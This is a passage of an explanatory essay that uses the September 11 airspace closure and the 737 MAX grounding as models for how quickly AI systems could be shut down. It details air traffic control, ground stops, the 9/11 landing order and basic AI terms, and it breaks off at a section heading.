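# The September 11 airspace closure and the 737 MAX grounding as models for a fast shutdown of AI

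## How air traffic is directed and what counts as a shutdown

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States and runs the country's air traffic control. On September 11, 2001, after hijackers had begun flying airliners into buildings, the FAA stopped every departure in the country and ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land, and US airspace was nearly empty within hours.

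In March 2019 regulators grounded one airliner model, the Boeing 737 MAX, after two of these planes had crashed within five months. Countries banned it one after another over three days, with the United States among the last, and no single office gave the order. All other airliner models kept flying.

In both the September 11 airspace closure and the 737 MAX grounding, officials took hours or days to halt a large and profitable technology that people relied on daily. The two cases are obvious precedents to consider when asking whether a government or a company could stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems in an emergency. Whether they apply to AI depends on how officials stopped the flights, which they did mostly through the ordinary system for directing aircraft.

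### Permission to fly

Pilots fly under one of two sets of rules. Under visual flight rules (VFR), the pilot stays in clear weather and is responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), the pilot may fly through cloud and depends on a controller to keep other traffic at a safe distance. Airlines fly almost entirely under IFR, while much of general aviation (private and other small-scale flying) is under VFR.

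Each instrument flight needs permission, which is the important difference for a shutdown. *§ 91.173 ATC clearance and flight plan required*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), requires a pilot to file a flight plan and then receive a clearance before flying on instruments in controlled airspace, where controllers direct traffic. The plan gives the aircraft's identity, route, airports, fuel and estimated times. The clearance is the controller's authorization to fly a particular route. Visual flights are mostly exempt from these requirements. According to CFI Notebook's *VFR & IFR Flight Plans*, a guide for student pilots, a visual flight plan is optional for most domestic trips and mainly helps rescuers if the aircraft doesn't arrive.

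A pilot must still follow the clearance after takeoff. Under *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the same code, a pilot may deviate from it only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or to follow an alert from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. In good weather, a pilot at lower altitudes may also cancel the instrument plan and continue flying visually. Pilots cannot do this in Class A airspace, where airliners cruise, which starts at 18,000 feet in the United States.

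The clearance is therefore a chokepoint, a point that all of an activity must pass through and that a few people can close. A controller can keep an airliner on the ground by refusing clearance or simply not giving it, without disabling the aircraft or blocking the runway.

Controllers talk to pilots by radio and follow them on radar. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), commission staff explained that controllers mainly watch the signal from a transponder, a device that transmits the aircraft's identity and altitude. This relies on the aircraft's cooperation. All aircraft above 10,000 feet had to carry a working transponder, but it could be switched off. Controllers can then fall back on primary radar, which picks up echoes from any object but does not show an aircraft's identity or altitude. Controllers at the regional centers did not usually display those echoes, so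 they had to change their screen settings to see them on September 11, after hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the four planes. Anyone who orders a shutdown needs some such means of tracking to know whether it has worked.

### From the tower to the Command Center

A tower controller clears a flight to take off, a terminal approach control handles it around a busy airport, and then one of 22 regional Air Route Traffic Control Centers takes over. These centers handle all traffic above 18,000 feet, according to PhillyVoice's *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all flights* (2026). Above them, the Air Traffic Control System Command Center, which in 2001 was in Herndon, Virginia, manages the flow of traffic across the country so that no airport or stretch of sky gets more aircraft than its controllers can handle.

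Officials fairly low in this structure have the power to stop traffic. In the FAA's *Section 3. Line of Authority*, part of its handbook for air traffic facilities, a national operations manager works under the manager of the Command Center and supervises the traffic management officers, who supervise the specialists. A national operations manager, whose rank is that of a shift supervisor and well below the head of the agency, issued the nationwide ground stop on September 11.

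A regional center can also act on its own, closing its airspace based on what its controllers see. It does this by declaring "ATC zero", as New York Center did that morning, after which no aircraft may depart from, arrive at or cross that airspace. Because the centers work independently, information stays scattered among them. Four centers tracked the four hijacked aircraft, and the 9/11 Commission's staff pointed out that New York, Cleveland and Indianapolis did not necessarily know what Boston knew. A national stop therefore requires someone to combine the centers' information first.

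### Four kinds of stop

News reports tend to call any halt to flying a "grounding" or a "shutdown". Four different measures hide behind those words.

| Measure | What it stops | Who can order it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground stop | Departures that meet set criteria, up to every departure in the country | A local facility, briefly and in its own area; otherwise the Command Center | Normally, all aircraft in flight |
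| Landing order | Flights already in the air | The Command Center, acting through controllers, on September 11 | Military and emergency flights |
| Airspace closure | Flying in a stated volume of air | The national aviation authority, by legal notice | Listed exceptions, and all air outside the volume |
| Type grounding | Flights by one model of aircraft, whoever operates it | Each country's regulator, for its own airspace and its own airlines | Every other model |

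The ground stop is a routine tool governed by the FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*. It overrides all other traffic measures, usually comes with little or no warning, and keeps each affected aircraft on the ground until whoever started the stop agrees to release it. It can be limited to departures for San Francisco, for example, or to departures that would enter one sector of airspace. Typical reasons are a runway closed for snow, an accident, severe weather across the usual routes, or a control facility that can no longer function. A facility may impose a local stop if the problem lies wholly inside its own area and should pass within 30 minutes, but it must tell the Command Center beforehand and needs its approval to extend the stop. Anything wider is a "national" ground stop, which the Command Center runs, though many national stops concern only one airport. The Command Center is supposed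 to consult the affected facilities and airlines first, "time permitting".

Each stop also has an update time, when managers will review it. The NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, warns pilots not to mistake this for a departure time, since the Command Center may extend the stop then. Managers also rate the chance of an extension as low, medium or high. So the people ordering a stop do not have to know how long it will last, which presumably makes it easier to order one.

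The FAA rarely stops every departure in the country. On November 13, 2026, a telecommunications failure hit the regional centers, and a controller at Chicago Center reported having "lost all frequencies", according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’*. The FAA first halted traffic in Chicago and then, at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time, the whole country. The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026) reported that this was only the second nationwide stop since September 11; the first, in January 2023, lasted less than two hours. The Command Center issued the order as an advisory, and controllers passed it on by radio.

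No one ordered airliners already in the air to land early. More than 3,000 flights were heading to US airports at that moment, according to tracking data in The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026), and they flew on and landed. The FAA handled inbound international flights case by case. Canada's air navigation provider reported no effect on its operations. The FAA lifted the stop at 8:15 p.m., after a little over four hours.

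The stop was close to total for airline traffic, but the episode also showed that withholding clearances cannot stop every flight. A visual flight from a small airfield without a tower may need no clearance. Walsh (2026), in *AOPA Calls for Clearer Ground Stop Guidance for GA Pilots*, reported that the FAA never made clear whether its order covered visual flights. Some pilots kept flying, while controllers told others to land. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, complained that the FAA had not issued a NOTAM, the standard written notice to pilots. "Pilots shouldn't have to guess whether that includes them," said David Boulter, the association's vice president of regulatory affairs.

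A landing order is much more work for controllers than a ground stop. A parked aircraft is already in a safe state, a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, and controllers only have to leave it there. An aircraft in flight cannot stop where it is. Someone has to pick a nearer airport with a long enough runway and room to park, give the pilot a new clearance, and keep the aircraft apart from all the others landing at the same time. The work grows with the number of aircraft, and it requires working radios and radar. This is probably why the FAA did not order flights to land in November 2026, when the failure was in the controllers' own communications and it was safer to let flights continue.

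An airspace closure makes it illegal to fly in the closed airspace, even for a pilot flying visually from a grass strip who never speaks to a controller. A ground stop, by contrast, holds an airliner on the ground because no controller will release it. The FAA's facility handbook accordingly covers temporary flight restrictions, the usual legal form of a closure, in a different chapter from traffic management, and different people handle them. An FAA *Explanation of Changes* from about 2012 lists System Operations Security as the office in charge of restrictions under 14 CFR 99.7, the regulation for closures on national security grounds. A closure suits a ban that must last for days and allow exceptions, such as air ambulances, but it is a poor way to get an aircraft down in the next ten minutes.

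Air traffic control plays little part in a type grounding. The officials who certify aircraft as safe order airlines to park one model, and the airlines keep flying their other aircraft. Traffic managers can also hold only some kinds of aircraft, and one of the FAA's examples of a ground stop applies only to certain categories bound for Charlotte. But they do this to relieve congestion, and the stop ends when the congestion does. Regulators ground a type because they judge that the model itself may be dangerous, so the grounding lasts until they change their minds. A regulator can ban a model from its own country's airspace and forbid its own airlines to fly it anywhere, but it has no authority over a foreign airline flying the same model between two foreign cities.

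The United States used the ground stop, the landing order and the airspace closure together on September 11. In the 737 MAX case, one regulator after another issued a type grounding.

### Decision time and completion time

The speed of a shutdown depends on two intervals. Decision time runs from the triggering event to the order to stop, and completion time runs from the order until the activity has stopped.

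In November 2026 the decision time was about 24 minutes. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a page of questions and answers, puts the start of the technical problem at approximately 3:30 p.m., and the order came at 3:54. Completion time depends on whether the activity being stopped is departures or all flying. Departures stopped within minutes at any airport where controllers had the message, but flying never stopped completely because the FAA did not intend to clear the airspace.

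The starting point can be just as hard to define. The United States grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, but more than four months after the first. Which starting point is fair depends on what regulators could have known after the first crash.

Deciding on a shutdown and carrying it out can take very different amounts of time, as an invented example from outside aviation shows. Suppose a laboratory tells a food agency that a batch of canned soup contains a dangerous toxin, and the director signs a recall ten minutes later. Shops have already sold 40,000 of the cans and the agency has no list of buyers, so people keep finding them in their cupboards for the next two years. Now suppose the whole batch is still in one locked warehouse, but the director spends six weeks arguing with the manufacturer about the test before ordering the recall. A guard then keeps the door shut,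 and the recall is complete within a minute. A bolder director would speed up the second recall but not the first, which is slow because the agency can't reach the cans.

### Terms for AI systems

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Developers produce the weights through training, in which they feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of money. Running the model means using the finished weights to calculate a response to a user's request. A single request needs far less hardware than training does, but a popular model handles so many that the total is large. Most training and running of large models takes place in data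 centers, which are buildings full of computers with heavy power and cooling equipment. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps the file, and users reach the model over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

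## The decision to clear the sky on September 11

American Airlines Flight 11 left Boston for Los Angeles at 7:59. At 8:14 a controller at Boston Center told its pilots to climb, and they did not respond. The controller tried the emergency frequency, then asked the airline and other pilots for help. At 8:21 the aircraft's transponder stopped transmitting. The controller told his supervisor that something was seriously wrong, but neither of them suspected a hijacking, according to the final report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks.

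At 8:24 a hijacker, apparently meaning to address the passengers, said over the radio, "We have some planes." The controller could not make out the words. Seconds later he heard a voice ordering everyone not to move, and knew that hijackers had the aircraft. Boston Center's manager told a specialist to replay the tape of the garbled message. The center did not confirm to the Command Center that the hijacker had said the plural "planes" until 9:05, after two aircraft had crashed.

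Boston Center reported the hijacking to the Command Center at 8:28. The Command Center told FAA headquarters in Washington at 8:32 and opened a conference call between the Boston, New York and Cleveland centers. American 11 hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46. No one had told Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA, or Monte Belger, her acting deputy, of a confirmed hijacking when they learned from television that a plane had crashed.

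By then hijackers were also taking over United Airlines Flight 175. The New York Center controller responsible for the flight was also searching for American 11, and he took several minutes to notice that United 175's transponder code had changed. At about 8:55 a New York manager tried to tell the regional managers about a second hijacking, but they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11, and "refused to be disturbed". New York Center reached the Command Center at 9:01, and United 175 hit the South Tower two minutes later.

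### From regional stops to the landing order

The regional centers acted first. Boston Center stopped all departures from airports in its area immediately after the second impact, and at 9:05 New York Center declared "ATC zero", which closed its airspace to all traffic. AIN (2007), an aviation trade magazine, puts New York's spoken order at 9:06. A written order at 9:08 required aircraft already in New York's airspace to leave and held flights due to enter from the Washington and Cleveland centers. American Airlines stopped its own departures nationwide between 9:05 and 9:10, and United soon did the same.

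By 9:25 the Command Center also knew that American Airlines Flight 77, which had left Washington's Dulles airport for Los Angeles, was missing. A Command Center manager asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop. While the executives discussed it, the Command Center "went ahead and ordered one anyway", according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Improvising a Homeland Defense* (2004). Airliners already in the air kept flying.

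American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37. The pilot of a military cargo plane saw the crash and reported it to the control tower at Reagan National Airport within seconds. The Command Center learned of it from television news at 9:42. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered every FAA facility to tell all aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

The decision to issue the landing order therefore took from four minutes to more than an hour, depending on when the count starts. The table gives approximate minutes, calculated from the Commission's times.

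| Starting point | To the regional stops (9:05) | To the national ground stop (9:25) | To the landing order (9:42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Center recognizes a hijacking (8:25) | 40 | 60 | 77 |
| First impact (8:46:40) | 18 | 38 | 55 |
| Second impact (9:03:11) | 2 | 22 | 39 |
| Pentagon impact (9:37:46) | – | – | 4 |

Belger and Garvey both later put the landing order at 9:45, which would add three minutes to each figure in the last column.

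The second impact, at 9:03, is probably the fairest point from which to time the response. A hijacking did not then call for stopping other flights. Belger told the 9/11 Commission that the standard response was to get the aircraft safely on the ground and start negotiating. The crash at 8:46 looked to many people like an accident, and President Bush's first thought was pilot error. After 9:03, nearly everyone in the White House understood that it was an attack. The regional centers acted within about two minutes, while the Command Center took 22 minutes to stop departures nationally and 39 to order aircraft down.

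Much of the delay came from how officials understood the hijackings. Sliney testified that he had never known a hijacker who could fly the plane. He said he would have shut down more of the system "a lot sooner" if anyone had suggested that possibility to him when the first hijacking came in. The tape of American 11 might also have helped, since the word "planes", spoken 22 minutes before the first crash, suggested further hijackings.

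### Who gave the order

September 11 was Sliney's first day as national operations manager, though he had begun his air traffic career in 1964. The Commission concluded that the landing order was his, but he testified that it came from the advice of the supervisors and specialists around him. He said they had already stopped departures and were "searching for something more to do" when the Pentagon crash prompted them to act.

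For some time the public heard instead that the order came from Norman Mineta, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department included the FAA. Mineta told Congress on September 20, 2001 that he had called the agency and told it to bring all the planes down. Bob Woodward and Dan Balz then opened a *Washington Post* series with the scene. In their account, Belger said that the planes would come down at the pilots' discretion, and Mineta swore and told him to forget pilot discretion. Government Executive's *Transportation Secretary occupies an unlikely space* (2002) presented the shutdown as the chain of command "working as designed", with Garvey and Belger supplying information and Mineta deciding.

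According to *How Bob Woodward made Norman Mineta a false hero* (Green, 2002), reporters who covered transportation knew that Mineta did not deserve the credit for the order. Green's sources credited Belger, who they said had ordered flights down before Mineta called. Green also reported a speech by Don Phillips, the *Post*'s transportation correspondent. Phillips said that local FAA officials had started bringing planes down, that the Command Center and headquarters had agreed to extend this to the whole country, and that only then had someone asked Mineta for permission. Mineta, Phillips said, approved the plan by phone. The FAA official on the line filled a pause by remarking that they could have let the flights continue to their destinations. Mineta thought this meant the question was still open, and gave his famous order. Balz accepted that Phillips's version was probably accurate, but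 Woodward saw no need for a correction.

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, wrote that he had prompted the order by asking Garvey how long it would take to get every aircraft onto the ground (Farmer, Azzarello and Kara, 2008, *Real Heroes, Fake Stories*). This is hard to reconcile with the timing. The FAA joined Clarke's White House video conference only at 9:40, and the first subject was the security of the President and of federal buildings. If he asked Garvey there, his question had at most a few minutes to reach Herndon before the order went out.

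AIN reported that Garvey also issued the earlier order, the national ground stop, by voice at 9:26, following an order from Mineta, and signed the written advisory at 9:29. AIN evidently wrote this soon after the attacks, when officials were still revising their timeline. It noted that the Department of Transportation had at first said that Mineta ordered all airborne traffic to land at 9:25, which confuses the ground stop with the landing order. The Commission found that the Command Center began the ground stop at 9:25 without waiting for headquarters. Garvey's signature is compatible with that finding if she was approving a stop that had already begun.

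Farmer and colleagues state flatly that Sliney gave the landing order "on his own initiative". All three had served on the Commission's staff, so their article repeats its finding rather than independently confirming it. Belger's testimony is better support, because Green's sources credited him but he claimed no credit under oath. He said that he agreed with Sliney "completely", that the Command Center had the authority, and that people at the Department of Transportation were coming to the same conclusion at the same time.

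So Mineta may well have demanded that the planes come down, without having caused the landing order. Miles Kara, one of the three former staff members, argues in *9-11: The PEOC Pictures* that Mineta's memory of the morning was off by an hour, and that he mistook events from the approach of United 93, a later hijacked flight, for events from the approach of American 77. If Kara is right, at least some of what Mineta remembered happened after the landing order. Phillips gave the regional centers a larger part in that order than the Commission did, but in neither account did the FAA wait for an order from the secretary.

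### Why a shift manager could do it

At the hearing, Commission member Slade Gorton suggested to Sliney that the two decisions had not been his to make, "at one level at least". Sliney agreed, but said he had believed he had the authority because his job was the safe and efficient operation of the national airspace. Belger rejected the idea that Sliney had needed permission from headquarters.

The case for Sliney's authority is stronger for the ground stop than for the landing order. Command Center managers ordered ground stops every day, as Belger pointed out, although never for the whole country. Sliney called the national stop "a natural extension" of the stops that already covered Boston, New York and essentially the East Coast. He needed no new procedure and did not have to explain the order to the people who received it. If he had been wrong, he could have released the flights after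 an hour, and the airlines would have had a day of disruption.

The landing order had no such precedent in daily work. Mola's *The Day Nobody Flew* describes a 1962 exercise in which controllers practiced clearing the sky, and a written emergency plan existed, though the officials on duty were probably unaware of it. CNN (2002) therefore went too far in reporting that there were no procedures for the order and that no one had contemplated it. Sliney relied on a broad reading of his general duty. But his staff routinely issued national instructions, and facilities were used to carrying them out.

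He also had no reason to think that people higher up knew more. In *9-11: United 93*, Kara writes that confusion about that flight increased "the higher up the chain of command" one went. The Command Center also lacked some information, and relied on television for news of the Pentagon, but it was talking directly to the regional centers.

No one punished Sliney for acting first. He testified that the decisions had neither helped nor hurt his career. The closest thing to criticism he knew of was a secondhand report that someone had been surprised.

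### What failed in the same hour

The same organization handled other decisions badly that morning. Within minutes of the second impact, Boston Center had its controllers warn every aircraft in its airspace to tighten cockpit security. It then asked the Command Center to send the warning nationwide. The 9/11 Commission's final report puts this request at 9:07, while members at the hearing said 9:16. The Commission found no evidence that the Command Center acted on it.

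Sliney testified that Boston's request never reached him. The facility's manager had divided the work so that Sliney could concentrate on traffic, and another employee had taken over his desk and telephone. The Commission had evidence that Boston's call went to her, and Sliney said he could not believe that she had failed to pass it on somewhere. John White, a senior manager at the center, first heard of the request at the hearing and had always assumed that a warning went out. Some FAA officials told the Commission that warning pilots about security was the airlines' job.

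One airline employee, United dispatcher Ed Ballinger, did send a warning. At 9:19 he began messaging his 16 transcontinental flights to beware of cockpit intrusion. With so many flights to handle, he did not message United 93, bound from Newark to San Francisco, until 9:23. The captain asked him to confirm the message at 9:26, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28. A warning sent when Boston first asked for one could have given the crew about 20 minutes to prepare. It is uncertain whether they would have used the time, since the message they did receive puzzled them.

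The search for American 77 went wrong for different reasons. The aircraft turned off course at 8:54, and its transponder stopped transmitting two minutes later. The Indianapolis Center controller responsible for it did not know that hijackers had taken other planes that morning, so he assumed it had suffered a catastrophic failure. His center reported a possible crash and asked the Air Force to look for wreckage. FAA radar was picking up the aircraft the whole time, but for just over eight minutes the echoes did not appear on screens at Indianapolis, partly because of how the system's software processed them. When the echoes reappeared at 9:05, they were to the east, but the searchers were looking west and southwest, along the planned route.

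Controllers in Indianapolis did not learn of the other hijackings until about 9:20. Neither the Command Center nor headquarters then told the surrounding centers to search for unidentified radar echoes. The Command Center did alert the approach controllers at Dulles, who spotted a fast-moving target at 9:32. By then, American 77 had flown undetected toward Washington for 36 minutes.

The military got its information late, and some of it was wrong. Under the hijacking protocol, a controller's report had to go through FAA headquarters to the Pentagon's command center, which needed approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense before passing it to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command. Boston Center skipped these steps and called NORAD's northeastern sector directly at 8:37. The sector had nine minutes' notice before American 11 crashed, the most it received for any of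 the four aircraft. It heard about United 175 at about the time the plane crashed. At 9:34 it learned that American 77 was missing, and only because its staff had called Washington Center about something else.

That call concerned American 11, which had already been destroyed. At 9:21 Boston Center had passed on a report from FAA headquarters that the plane was still flying and heading for Washington. NORAD sent fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to meet it. Because of a misunderstanding over their flight plan, they flew east over the ocean and were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. The Commission never found the source of the false report.

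Conference calls should have connected the FAA and the Pentagon, but they didn't. The FAA added the Pentagon's command center to its hijacking call at 9:20, and Belger assumed from 30 years' experience that someone there was listening, but an officer was only checking in now and then. The Pentagon opened its own call at 9:29 and asked the FAA for an update, but got no answer because no one had connected the FAA.

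The failure to request fighters for United 93 shows how much it mattered at what level a decision was made. At about 9:36 Cleveland Center asked whether anyone had called the military, and offered to contact a nearby base itself. The Command Center replied that people well above them had to make that decision. Six minutes later Sliney cleared the sky without asking anyone. At 9:49 the Command Center told headquarters that somebody would have to decide within ten minutes whether to send fighters, and the person on the line answered that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never made the request. The sector first heard of United 93 at 10:07, four minutes after it crashed.

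### Whether the order stopped an attack

The landing order stopped none of the four hijackings. When Sliney gave it, three of the aircraft had already crashed, and hijackers had controlled United 93 for about 14 minutes, so its pilots could not follow the order. The passengers attacked the hijackers at 9:57, and the aircraft crashed in a Pennsylvania field at 10:03, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

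A faster ground stop would not have helped either, unless it had come before the first impact. United 93, the last of the four to take off, left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. To hold it there, the FAA would have had to stop departures within 17 minutes of Boston controllers recognizing the hijacking of American 11. A landing order right after the second impact would have had a better chance of helping, because the hijackers did not attack United 93 until 25 minutes later, and the order would at least have alerted the crew that something was badly wrong.

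The stops may have prevented hijackings that no one knows about. WHYY's *The 5th plane to be seized on 9/11* presents United Flight 23, from New York's Kennedy airport to Los Angeles, as a fifth target. Its first officer, Carol Timmons, confirmed that the plane was taxiing out when the airport shut down and that she barricaded the cockpit after an order to secure it. Those details do not show that hijackers were on board, and the Commission's account of the plot names only the four flights. If there was a plan to hijack United 23, New York's regional stop probably defeated it, well before Sliney acted.

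The order still made sense given what Sliney knew. Controllers were reporting more and more aircraft with suspicious courses or altitudes, and ordering every plane to land would help separate crews who obeyed from any who did not. At 9:41, a minute before the Command Center learned of the Pentagon crash, Boston Center reported Delta Flight 1989 as another possible hijacking. The Command Center was also watching the flight, which had not been hijacked and landed safely in Cleveland.

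## Landing the aircraft, keeping the sky closed and reopening it

Sliney's landing order reached pilots through controllers and through the airlines. The Command Center gave the order to every FAA facility, and controllers radioed it to the aircraft they were handling. The airlines told their crews by voice and through ACARS, which sends short text messages to the cockpit. The airlines' trade association had people at the Command Center that morning, a few feet from Bob Lamond of the NBAA, who described the scene in AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001).

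Each controller had to handle only a small share of the traffic. The 22 regional centers had about 4,500 aircraft between them, or around 200 each on average, and each center splits its airspace into sectors with their own controllers and radio frequencies. A sector could still be very busy. The Cleveland controller responsible for United 93, who did not answer the crew's first call, had sixteen flights shortly before 9:25 and was already rerouting several because of the stops in New York and Boston, according to *8.1 FAA Awareness*, a Rutgers Law Review account that includes recordings from the day.

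Alan Peterson, a private pilot from Michigan, was an hour from his destination in Maryland when a Washington approach controller gave him a short instruction to land immediately at the nearest available airport. He landed at College Park, a few miles from the capital, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Price Too High*.

The instruction to land at the nearest airport left airliner crews some room for judgment, because a jet at 35,000 feet normally needs about 100 miles to descend and then a long enough runway. AIN reported that most airliners went on to their destinations because those were the first suitable airports. Only three Southwest Airlines aircraft landed somewhere else, while Continental ordered 100 diversions. A US Airways flight from Philadelphia to Seattle landed at Willard Airport, a small field in Illinois. Gates at major airports filled within minutes, and later arrivals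 had to park on the taxiways, where they blocked other aircraft.

Controllers kept the aircraft apart using their ordinary rules. Two aircraft on radar generally had to stay at least five nautical miles apart, or three near an airport, unless their altitudes differed enough. Each flight then passed as usual from its regional center to an approach control and a tower.

The landing order greatly increased the number of flights that needed a new destination. Controllers normally rerouted about 20 aircraft an hour because of emergencies or bad weather. In the first 15 minutes after the order, they rerouted more than 1,100, or more than one per second. These figures come from *Fingerprint matching to start 9/11*, an archived mailing-list message that reproduces a USA Today reconstruction from August 2002.

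Conditions for the landing were close to ideal. The weather was clear over most of the eastern half of the country. According to Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World*, Tuesday was one of the two quietest travel days of the week and airlines had already cut flights because the economy was slowing. The ground stop had also ended departures about 17 minutes before the landing order, so controllers had almost no new flights to fit in and the runways were almost entirely free for arriving aircraft.

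### How many aircraft landed, and how fast

Published counts of the aircraft in the air run from 4,300 to nearly 4,900. The lowest was an early estimate of all the airborne targets controllers were tracking, according to AIN, and the FAA later revised it to 4,546. The figure of 4,873 that Garvey gave Congress on September 21 covered only aircraft flying on instruments.

Garvey's figure is puzzling, because instrument flights alone should not outnumber all tracked aircraft. She may have had a count from a few minutes earlier, or one that covered a larger area. The FAA's 2011 anniversary timeline adds to the confusion by describing the "more than 4,500" aircraft as flights on instrument plans at 9:45. USA Today's breakdown, about 3,300 commercial and 1,200 private aircraft, also comes to 4,500, but it includes aircraft that Canadian authorities ordered down. About 4,500 is a reasonable working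 figure for the aircraft that controllers had to bring down. Nobody seems to have counted the visual flights not talking to a controller, so the total number in the air was probably higher.

USA Today reported that almost 75 percent of the aircraft landed within an hour of the order, and the FAA reported the sky over the 48 contiguous states clear of commercial and private flights at 12:15. The table combines those reports with the 4,500 figure. It uses the FAA's time for the order, 9:45, which is three minutes later than the Commission's.

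| Time | Minutes after the order | Aircraft still flying | Average landings per minute since the previous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:45 | 0 | About 4,500 | – |
| 10:45 | 60 | A little over 1,100 | About 56 |
| 12:15 | 150 | None, according to the FAA | About 13 |

Over the whole two and a half hours, aircraft landed at an average of 30 a minute, which is close to the usual rate. AIN put normal weekday traffic at 40,000 flights, or 28 landings a minute around the clock and perhaps 40 during the day. Even in the first hour, aircraft landed perhaps 40 percent faster than usual, and the difference is smaller if normal traffic includes private flights. The country's runways could handle that many arrivals, but finding new destinations for so many flights at once was harder.

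The time the last aircraft landed is less clear. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre 2021), an article based on FAA records at the National Archives, gives 12:16 p.m., as does the FAA's timeline. But AIN reported that the last airliner in the continental United States landed at 2:07 p.m., and that the FAA had officially given 2:16 p.m. for the whole national airspace. The FAA's two times could differ because the national airspace extends beyond the 48 states, but that would not explain AIN's time of 2:07. Nearly all aircraft therefore landed within about two and a half hours, but the last few may have taken more than four.

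### Flights over the oceans

When the United States closed its airspace to flights from overseas, those already on their way needed somewhere else to land. Roughly 500 were crossing the Atlantic toward North America and 90 the Pacific, and one or two entered Canadian airspace every minute. *Four Days in September* (Cader, 2002), a booklet for the Canadian transport department, describes how officials in Ottawa handled them.

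John Read coordinated the department's response. He had Nav Canada, the company that runs the country's air traffic control, contact every flight. Those with enough fuel to return had to turn back, and the rest could land in Canada, mostly at airports on the east coast. Read recalled that this took five minutes. Nav Canada turned back 270 flights over the Atlantic and directed another 224, carrying more than 33,000 passengers, to Canadian airports. USA Today put the number of diverted jets at 252. Some European airlines had acted on their own, with Air France recalling seven flights and SAS sending four to Iceland.

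Canada tracked the diverted aircraft and their passengers through a system it called Operation Yellow Ribbon. Officials had to consider that hijackers might be on these planes too, and flights from Europe avoided the busiest airports in central Canada. Small airports near the Atlantic took much of the traffic. Stephenville, in Newfoundland, which normally screened about 37 passengers a day, received eight wide-body jets and more than 1,700 people.

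Gander, a Newfoundland town of about 10,000, received 38 airliners with 6,656 people on board. Its airport, like other small ones in the region, had no room for so many aircraft near the terminal, so they parked nose to tail on the runways. Across Canada, officials kept passengers on board until they had searched everyone and matched every bag to its owner, and many people waited 16 hours or more. Gander's residents then fed and housed the passengers for three or four days. The mayor said the town had tried to discourage residents from taking passengers home, because no one knew who they were, but many did anyway.

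A communications mix-up made one diversion look like another hijacking. NORAD told the tower at Whitehorse, in the Yukon, that fighters were escorting two Korean Air jumbo jets there and that hijackers might control one of them. Police put snipers on the terminal roof, and the authorities evacuated the city center.

The United States could refuse these flights because Canada accepted them. Otherwise, the aircraft too low on fuel to turn back would have had to land at American airports, and the FAA would have had to let possibly hijacked planes approach the coast. Canada took on that risk and several days of work for its airports and towns, while also grounding its own civil flights.

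### The legal closure and the military plan

For most of the first hour, the closure depended on what controllers told pilots. At 10:39 the FAA issued a NOTAM, FDC 1/9731, that closed every civil airport in the country to takeoffs and landings. At 11:06 the Command Center issued Advisory 036, which suspended operations throughout the national airspace, though AIN could not establish how this differed from the earlier orders. The written rules came after most of the aircraft had landed. Taken literally, the NOTAM banned landings by more than 1,000 aircraft still in the air, but controllers kept guiding them in to land.

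The notice mattered more for flights that had not yet taken off. The country had 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without, where officials acknowledged they would have trouble preventing visual takeoffs. The military enforced the ban in the air. On September 12 two F-16s escorted a small Cessna to the ground near Martinsburg, West Virginia, and AIN heard unconfirmed reports of at least a dozen similar cases. Some operators tried to get around the rules with false call signs. The FAA later warned pilots that they could face deadly force for entering restricted airspace, according to the summary of agency records in the National Security Archive's *FAA Believed Second 9/11 Plane Heading Towards NY for Emergency Landing* (2005).

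The government had had a plan for clearing the sky in wartime since 1971, called SCATANA (Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids). Once a defense emergency, such as a Soviet bomber attack, was confirmed, all nonmilitary aircraft would have to land, and only flights on a wartime priority list, headed by the President's, could use the airspace. The plan also provided for controlling the radio beacons that aircraft used to navigate, since an enemy could use them too.

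Whether anyone invoked SCATANA on September 11 depends on what counts as invoking it. AIN's first report said that the military, the FAA and Canada's transport department had put its main procedures into effect without using the name. General Ralph Eberhart, the commander of NORAD, later told the 9/11 Commission that he had used a modified version. It left the navigation beacons on, kept the FAA in charge of aircraft still flying, and let police and medical flights continue. These changes were sensible, because the full plan could have deprived pilots of navigation signals while controllers were trying to land thousands of aircraft.

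The plan probably did not cause the landings, since Sliney and his staff apparently did not know of it. The landing order also preceded at least some of the military announcements. In western Canada, at least, civil controllers had already emptied the sky when a radio call went out for ESCAT, a similar emergency plan. Doug Mein, a Canadian air navigation official, heard the call while flying home from Edmonton to Ottawa and understood that NORAD had taken control of the skies. By then the frequencies were so quiet that he heard only one other aircraft during the entire flight.

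Military, police, firefighting and medical flights were exempt, and so were evacuations from the path of a tropical storm approaching the Gulf coast. For each medical, military or police flight, the Command Center recorded the reason for the trip, the route, and the name and social security number of everyone on board, then gave the flight its own transponder code, according to a day-by-day log from AIN (2007). On September 12 officials let a plane cross the country to collect a rare antivenom for a snake handler in Florida. With so few aircraft flying, controllers could easily check each one against its stated mission.

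### Reopening in stages

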